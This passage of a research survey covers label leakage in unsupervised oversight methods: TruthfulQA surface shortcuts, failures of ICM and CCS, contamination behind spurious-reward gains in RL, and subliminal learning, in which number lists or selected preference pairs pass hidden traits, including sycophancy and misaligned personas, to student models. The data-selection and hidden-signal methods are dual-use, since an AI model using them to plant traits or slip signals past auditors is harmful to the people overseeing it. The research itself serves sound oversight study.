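Another weakness of TruthfulQA is that surface features of its answers partly reveal which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including answer length and the number of negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. They also cite a language model that reached 83% after training on the answer choices alone. Both classifiers were trained on labels, and Namjoo and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark with one true and one false answer per question. Still, a search for coherent labels might find a pattern as simple as the frequency of "no" and "not" without being given any labels, and a high score would then partly reflect that shortcut.

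The match with ground truth also depended on the amount of training data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on ground-truth labels improved by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested improved less, in most cases not at all, and some collapsed to 50–55%. They didn't test ICM at this size.

### Reproductions and early stopping

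Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code, although the authors confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

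Shrivastava and colleagues refused to report the 75% as ICM's performance because that would have meant stopping the search at its best point, which cannot be found without ground-truth labels. Using labels to choose the stopping point is the same leak as using them to choose the best checkpoint in weak-to-strong training, but it is more serious here because the choice makes a difference of 29 points. There is no evidence that Wen and colleagues stopped their searches this way.

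Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) later got better results with ICM in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, where they used it to predict the opinions and preferences of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest coherence score, which can be computed without ground truth. Used as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on questions about national opinion, compared with 71.2% for labels from the actual survey. On political questions from US surveys, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

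Mahbub and colleagues also changed labels at random to make a set that was as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. These labels did about eight points worse on both surveys, so coherence seems to matter as well as accuracy. The study isn't fully independent, since Shi Feng is an author of both papers, and it doesn't explain the collapse on Alpaca. But ICM can evidently work on tasks unrelated to the TruthfulQA rule.

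### Stress tests

Shrivastava and colleagues warned that their results came from ideal conditions. Their training sets were roughly balanced, every example had an objective answer, and no other feature was more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time in experiments that include the imbalance tests on GSM8K and Ctrl-Z. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy, so their results apply to ICM only by analogy.

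One test mixed mathematics problems with questions of political opinion that have no correct answer. A good method should assign high confidence to its answers on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them assigned about as much confidence on the politics. Bootstrapping ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

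To test the effect of prominent features, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and chose one at random to alter. Adding a character who agreed with the chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement does the most harm because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

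The competing feature also occurs naturally in some of the test datasets. LIAR, for example, consists of political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. The methods did well when the prompt was about political leaning, but when it was about accuracy, nearly all of them still sorted the statements by leaning. The exception was a combination of many PCA probes, but it did not help in the same way on a set of news comments, where toxicity displaced the feature specified in the prompt.

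Even these experiments used some labels. Canavan and colleagues chose the CCS layer that worked best on ordinary GSM8K and used AUROC to pick each unsupervised probe's direction. Both choices favour the methods being tested, so the failures are, if anything, understated.

A high score on a clean benchmark shows that a model can do the task, but it is only weak evidence that the method would find correct answers on other datasets. On ordinary GSM8K, correctness is the most prominent difference between two solutions, and researchers know this only because they can check the answers. An overseer with a new dataset could run the same method, get confident and coherent labels, and not know whether they tracked accuracy or political leaning. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where nobody would have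 the labels needed to tell whether the method had found the wrong feature.

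## Experiments on memorised answers in label-free reinforcement learning

CCS and ICM both bring out what a pretrained model already treats as likely. If a benchmark's answers were in the pretraining data, the model treats them as likely too, and a label-free method can raise the score by retrieving them. Researchers have studied this most closely in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where some models improved even when their rewards were random.

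### Rewards without labels

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a problem, and a program called a verifier compares each final answer with the correct one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

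$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Label-free versions replace the verifier with other sources of reward, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) categorise in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Majority voting rewards a response if its answer is the most common among the model's own responses. Confidence rewards favour responses that the model gives a high probability, or responses in which its predictions have low entropy, meaning that it is rarely unsure of the next word. Both kinds rely on the model usually being right when its responses agree or when it is confident. Other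 rewards come from an outside check, such as running a program, which an overseer can often do without knowing the answer.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

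| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting achieved 93% of the supervised gain, but coin tosses achieved 74% of it. Only 5.7 of the 27.1 points gained with majority voting therefore go beyond what the same training achieved with no information about the answers.

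The "incorrect label" reward isn't label-free, because Shao and colleagues needed the true answers to find the problems that the majority got wrong. This use of the answers is unlikely to explain the gain, since the training then rewarded the wrong answers.

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with the same random and incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use few or no labels, which again worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

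In theory, a random reward should teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey research on faulty verifiers and give the strength of the learning signal as

$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{correct})$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A coin toss has $J = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so training should drift aimlessly, and a verifier that rewards only wrong answers has $J = -1$, so training should collapse. Qwen's gain of 21.4 points must therefore come from something other than the reward.

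### Completing half-finished questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had read the test problems in pretraining. They cut each problem short, gave the model the beginning and let it continue. They then measured two things:

- Partial-prompt completion rate is the share of problems for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly. They also report a looser measure of overlap.
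- Partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the continuation contains the correct answer, although the model never saw the whole question.

The two model families produced very different results with the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench, the newer benchmark, dates from May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500: text completed | MATH-500: answer correct | LiveMathBench: text completed | LiveMathBench: answer correct |
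|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The completion rates are strong evidence of pretraining contamination, because mathematical ability is not enough to reproduce the second half of a question word for word. Even when given only 40% of the text, Qwen completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

The answer accuracies are harder to interpret. This Llama model got only 1.6% of the answers right when it saw the full questions, so its 2.4% on partial questions is weak evidence about what it had memorised. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better comparison. It got 43.6% right with full questions and 15.0% with 60% of the text, so either it had memorised some problems too or a partial question is sometimes enough to work out the answer. LiveMathBench is also much harder. Qwen got only 7% of the answers right on it with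 the full questions, so its accuracy could not fall much on partial ones.

A better comparison uses two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. Given the full questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.3% on the 2024 problems and 16.7% on the 2025 problems, so the newer set was no harder for it. Given 60% of the text, it still scored 13.3% on 2024 but scored 0% on 2025. The difference is only four problems, but it is consistent with the completion rates of 20% for 2024 and 0% for 2025.

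Qwen's results suggest that it had memorised answers or solutions as well as questions. Memorising the questions alone would leak no labels. If Qwen had done only that, and then solved the questions it completed at its usual MATH-500 accuracy of 72.2%, it would have got about 39% right, not 53.6%. However, memorised questions may be easier, and a completion with one changed word counts as a failure, which may undercount the questions Qwen had memorised. Wu and colleagues also found orderly solutions in the continuations, and think the corpus probably included worked answers.

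Further training can hide memorisation from this test. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%. That training is unlikely to have erased the problems, so a low completion rate is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark. The same caution applies to Llama, whose apparent lack of contamination Wen and colleagues cited in defence of ICM.

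### Random arithmetic

To test whether memory explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have read. They wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them, joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

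$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.0004$$

A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would rarely reward anything. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

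where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1, an answer of 9000 earns 0.48, and an answer of 0 earns nothing.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above its best-of-16 score from before training. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave at most a small gain, which faded as the problems got longer. With inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, performance collapsed quickly. The theory predicts these outcomes for $J = 1$, $0$ and $-1$, respectively.

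Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The other explanation they considered is that Qwen is so good at mathematics that almost any training helps it, but they argue that random rewards should then have helped on clean problems too.

### What else the arithmetic task changes

The experiment does not isolate the effect of memory, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. MATH-500 problems need an idea and then a short calculation, while RandomCalculation problems need only a long calculation with awkward decimals. Training with random rewards could strengthen a useful habit, such as setting a problem out clearly, that helps only with MATH-500. The scoring also differs, since MATH-500 counts exact answers and RandomCalculation gives partial credit.

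Difficulty also matters because of clipping, which GRPO uses to keep training stable. Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of each token, usually to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and under random rewards the effects of the two limits roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can have an effect, and it pushes the token's probability back up. Over many updates, random rewards can therefore make a model more likely to do what it already does often.

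Wu and colleagues use this effect of clipping to explain their results. The numbers in Qwen's MATH-500 answers had high probabilities before training, while those in its ten-step calculations often had probabilities near 0.5. But a number can have a high probability because the model has memorised it or because the problem is easy. Clipping would strengthen it in both cases, so the failure on ten-step arithmetic doesn't show which reason explains the high probabilities on MATH-500.

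Comparing the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests is fairer because both set the same kind of task. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, against 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training cutoff, no reward other than ground truth raised the score by more than 4.5 points. This supports the view that contamination explains the gains, but the difference between 10.2 and 4.5 points amounts to fewer than two problems out of 30.

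### Habits and prompt templates

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen useful habits from pretraining. Their main example is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to solve a problem and makes up the output, because it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

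Shao and colleagues also tested the Python habit directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect-label reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they present it only as a case study.

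This kind of habit isn't item-level leakage. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen still does well on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it couldn't do by repeating memorised answers. But it stops writing code when a problem is retold as a different story. The model may have learned worked solutions to particular types of problem, which falls between recalling an answer and reasoning from scratch.

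A simpler explanation is that the untrained model's score understated its ability. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions in this format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official template and 72.2% without it. In *Spurious Rewards*, training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, so removing the template achieves about as much without training.

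Majority voting raised the score by about 4 points from a starting point of 72.2%, and correct rewards raised it by about 6. These figures are rough because they combine two evaluation set-ups. Choosing the better prompt by its test score also uses labels. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, differed from those in official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

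The template explains why training had so much performance to recover, but not whether that performance came from memory. Wu and colleagues read the return to 72.2% as a sign that it did, but a model that could solve the problems without having memorised the answers would show the same rise if the markers had initially confused it.

### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that Qwen got worse at modelling language while forming a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

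To locate the shortcut, the researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how many correct answers this restored. Copying worked well up to layers 18–20, then suddenly stopped working at layer 21. They think the middle layers trigger the retrieval and later layers adapt to it. By turning certain neurons in these layers up or down, they could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated benchmarks. Copying activations restored very little in Llama.

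This is good evidence that training changed a particular part of the network, but weaker evidence that the part stores memorised answers. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model could always solve but got wrong before training because of the template.

It is also doubtful that MinervaMath, one of their two contaminated benchmarks, is contaminated. They chose it because its scores changed so much under training. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only 0.37% of them, barely more than on LiveMathBench. If random rewards raise scores on a benchmark that the model can't recite, something besides memorised questions is probably involved. It would be more informative to split MATH-500 into problems the model can and can't complete,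 and compare the gains on each.

### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards sometimes help on newly generated problems, which would not happen if memorised test items were the only cause of the gains. They gave new arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K to OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different points in training.

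At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards only 4.3. Its developers then began a second stage of training on higher-quality, more task-focused text. Early in this stage, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The effect was erratic, with four of the eight runs producing most of the gain. Across twelve versions of the model from the second stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

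In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real test problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. Training on random tokens can't teach a model any answers, so it must have made some existing skill easier to use, perhaps just a more reliable way of writing out answers.

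Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that contamination isn't the explanation, and they reject clipping too. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens, and the model often improved more with clipping turned off. Shao and colleagues had found that performance in runs without clipping rose or fell by chance, and they still name clipping as the cause in their revised paper.

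Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 responses, this expression equals 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it also equals all the useful signal a perfect verifier would have given. Rewards assigned by coin toss therefore lose all of that signal on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less in absolute terms only because it had less to learn. This may explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

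Chen and colleagues' main experimental evidence is a stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, whose MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% with random rewards. They acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation. A smaller Qwen model that may also be contaminated did not improve as much. Contamination is therefore probably not sufficient for a large gain, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't necessary either. It probably still contributes to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much.

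### Rise and collapse

Majority voting and confidence rewards do depend on the model's answers, so they can guide training in a way that coin tosses can't. He and colleagues show that what they do is sharpen the model's existing preferences. Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability $p$. Training fully on the majority-vote reward would change this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

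where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

He et al. tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the settings of five label-free rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

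If training only sharpened the model towards its most common answer to each problem, and those answers stayed the same, accuracy would settle at that of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. The later collapse suggests that training on some problems changes the answers to others. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable and runs with 512 or more collapsed, which fits this explanation.

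In one run, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and its scores on the contest sets AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. They take this as evidence that sharpening on one problem can help on others. But Wu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 base models could complete many problems from both sets when given only part of the text. The gain may therefore have the same mixed causes as the gains from random rewards.

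### Stopping with labels

When accuracy rises and then collapses, the measured result depends on when training stops. Suppose accuracy starts at 40%, peaks at 55% and ends at 10%. A researcher who checks accuracy against the true answers and keeps the best version will report a gain of 15 points. An overseer without those answers would see only the majority-vote reward, which is still rising when accuracy starts to fall. If the overseer trains to the end, accuracy will finish 30 points below where it started.

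The stopping rule needs labels, as does early stopping on ground truth in weak-to-strong training, so the method as a whole is supervised even though its reward is label-free. A fair comparison would give a rival method the same labelled examples to train on or put in its prompt.

Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids the problem only if nobody chose that number by looking at accuracy in earlier runs on similar data. Training on a small set of problems is safer. He and colleagues saw no collapse in that setting, although they needed labels to discover that too.

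He and colleagues also propose using the collapse to predict, with little compute, how much a model would gain from supervised training. They record the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, and say that this needs no ground-truth labels. But they define reward accuracy as agreement between the majority-vote reward and the true reward, so calculating it requires those labels. An overseer without them would need a different warning sign, such as a sudden change in response length.

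Choosing the best run by its score also inflates the result, as it does with the research agents' seeds. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, 16 runs with random rewards started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run reached 80%. Reporting only that run would give a gain of 66.5 points.

Mao and colleagues prove a theorem about when training with random rewards uses no information about correct answers. The rewards must be independent of the responses, and every training decision, including when to stop and which run to keep, must ignore the verifier. Changing the answer key would then not affect training. The same check works for majority voting and confidence rewards. If a different answer key would have led the researcher to keep a different model, labels have leaked into the result.

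## Experiments on hidden signals in model-generated data

Someone with access to a model's pretraining text could search it for memorised answers. But since 2025, researchers have shown that text from one model can change another model in ways that nobody can detect by reading the text. Label-free experiments often use model-generated text as auxiliary data, and labels can influence that text through the model that generated it. Most experiments on hidden signals pass on a trait, such as a love of owls, and only a few pass on the answers to a task.

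### Number lists from a teacher that loves cats

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, set out the usual design in four steps:

1. The researcher gives a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love cats.
2. The teacher answers requests that have nothing to do with the trait.
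3. A student model trains on the requests and answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. The researcher asks the student about subjects related to the trait.

In the best-known version, the researcher starts with a teacher model that favours a particular animal. Each prompt contains a few numbers and a request for up to ten more. The researcher discards every answer that isn't a plain list of numbers, so the training data can't contain the animal's name. A student model trained on the remaining lists still often names the same animal as its favourite.

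How often a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained copies of one Qwen model on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the student named cats 3% of the time, effectively no transfer. With the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it named them 87% of the time. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix, built from two much thinner matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 1 trains 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

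Results also differ between studies of the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got Llama 3.1 8B to name the target animal almost every time, but the same model barely changed in Hu and colleagues' standard tests. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists per animal and Hu and colleagues used 10,000, which may explain part of the difference. Feng and colleagues found that more unique lists strengthen the transfer at every LoRA rank, and that with 500,000 lists even full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set was less effective. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, the higher-rank students still showed a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800 lists had produced.

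### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through number lists requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and they proved a theorem that partly explains why. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the main step. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the rates at which the model's outputs change with each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training on the squared difference then moves the student's weights in the direction

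$$d \approx \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\big]\,\Delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training inputs. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2\big] \ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whatever the subject of the outputs it copies, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs.

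Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights. Training changes the teacher's weights by 3 and 4, and the student then learns to copy an output that equals the first weight. The student's output differs from the teacher's by 3, so its weights move in the direction (3, 0). The angle between this direction and the teacher's, (3, 4), has a cosine of 0.6, so the student moves closer to the teacher. The dot product of the two directions is 3². If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, so the dot product would no longer be a square and could be negative.

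The theorem covers only the beginning of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement near the shared starting point, with no guarantee for later steps once the teacher has moved far away. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes the same limitation. The theorem also does not indicate how much of a trait will transfer.

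Cloud and colleagues also created a small experiment with handwritten digits, which Madl repeated. The network has one output for each digit and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns from labelled images, using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match its extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classifies real digits well above chance. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses that it does so without having seen any digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

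The digit experiment is a case of label leakage. The labels shaped the teacher's inner layers, which also determine its extra outputs, and the student learned enough from those outputs to recognise new digits. The leakage is therefore rule-level, although the data look like noise to any reader.

### Rival explanations in language models

The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers can convey a liking for cats specifically. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A language model has many more tokens (words or parts of words) than dimensions in which to represent them, so raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises that of unrelated tokens such as "087". An owl-loving teacher therefore writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that copies this becomes more likely to say "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later excluded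 the entangled tokens from the training data and still found transfer. They trace the signal to divergence tokens, the rare tokens at which teachers with different biases would continue a list differently.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that both accounts locate the signal without explaining how it changes the student. They propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes a model's behaviour one way when somebody adds it to the model's activations. They measured the average shift that the cat prompt caused in the teacher's activations and ran two tests:

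- When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the preference.
- When they dropped the prompt and added only the shift, students did acquire the preference.

Training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the effect.

This account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and none of these four transferred through number lists. The account can also explain why the teacher and student need the same base model. A cat vector makes any model talk more about cats, but it also has side effects specific to each model, such as slightly changing which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the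 side effects, which pass on the preference for cats only to a model with the same internal structure.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether these side effects are essentially noise. If a cat-loving model chose numbers for their association with cats, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, random noise in its weights should weaken the signal. When they added the same noise to the teacher and the student, the transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

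Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. In their experiments, students imitated a vector only if the researchers had used one to bias the teacher, not if they had prompted it. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe computed their vector from requests like "Tell me about cats" rather than from the prompt's effect on number requests. But that can't explain why they also failed when they trained a new vector directly on the prompted teachers' lists. The two studies mostly used different models, so the answer may depend on the model.

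Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that similar traits often produce similar data, which should not happen if the link between traits and numbers were pure noise. Number lists from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. However, each trait was compared with 29 others, and the teacher's trait came first about 25% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance. A rule about which answers are better might therefore also reach a student in a less specific form. For instance, a rule to cite sources might give the student a preference for formal writing in general.

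Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, partly because it peaked at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak and showed that it came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. Blank and colleagues argue that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Feng and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent and 100,000 unique lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

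They suggest that restricting the training favours simple changes to the model, and that learning to love cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. They report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than how strong it typically is.

### Ordinary preference pairs that encode a trait

A hidden signal doesn't require a teacher that writes anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which only chooses examples from an existing preference dataset. The researcher picks a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, and a teacher model scores every preference pair. For a request $p$ with preferred response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the weight is

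$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p, s)}{P(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}$$

The weight $w$ measures how much the system prompt increases the difference between the teacher's log-probabilities for the preferred response and the other response. If the log-probabilities are −50 and −52 without the prompt and −49.5 and −52.5 with it, the difference grows from 2 to 3, so $w$ is 1. The researcher keeps the pairs with the highest weights and trains a student on them without the system prompt.

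In one example, Aden-Ali and colleagues prompted the teacher to answer in Spanish. The student trained on the chosen pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. They also produced students with a preference for particular animals and students with the persona of an evil ruler.

The explanation starts from the assumption that a model's log-probabilities are approximately the product of two vectors:

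$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ the request and response. Earlier measurements suggest that vectors with around 10,000 dimensions capture much of a model's behaviour. Under this assumption, a pair's weight measures how far it points in the direction of the trait. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but each still points slightly towards or away from it.

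The chosen pairs' slight alignments with the trait add up. If each pair has a cosine of only 0.02 with the trait's direction and otherwise points in a random direction, the sum of 100 pairs has a cosine of about 0.20 with the trait's direction, and the sum of 25,000 has a cosine of about 0.95. Real pairs are less independent than this, because many also push towards helpfulness or some other common quality. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on collections of single responses, which are often less varied, than on preference pairs.

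Unlike number lists, the chosen pairs also affect unrelated models. Hu and colleagues had a small OLMo model score 740,000 pairs and kept two sets of 25,000, one favouring sycophancy and the other misaligned behaviour. They trained five students on each set, four of them unrelated to the scoring model, and the chosen pairs increased the target trait more than randomly selected pairs did. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) attribute such transfer to $\psi$ being roughly the same in different models. This working hypothesis is plausible because models that learn from similar text should learn similar relationships between requests and responses.

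A related experiment suggests that signals that pass between models may be faintly readable. Draganov and colleagues had teacher models with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answer ordinary requests, then removed every answer in which a rule or an AI judge detected the preference. The remaining answers still influenced student models from other families. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers and AI judges could often identify.

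For oversight experiments, the selection step matters more than the Spanish example. Logit-linear selection leaves every response and label unchanged, and every pair looks ordinary. If a team filtered its auxiliary data with a model that already knew which answers the experiment counts as correct, the filtered data could carry that rule in the same way. Nobody has tested this for a withheld label.

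### Random answers that only the teacher knew

The cleanest demonstration that labels themselves can leak comes from Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They study soft labels, which give a teacher's probability for every possible answer and not just its choice. If the teacher gives answer $k$ a score of $z_k$, the soft label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

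The temperature $\tau$ sets how even the probabilities are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 37%, 33% and 30% at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, the top answer gets almost 100% and the information in the other scores is nearly gone.

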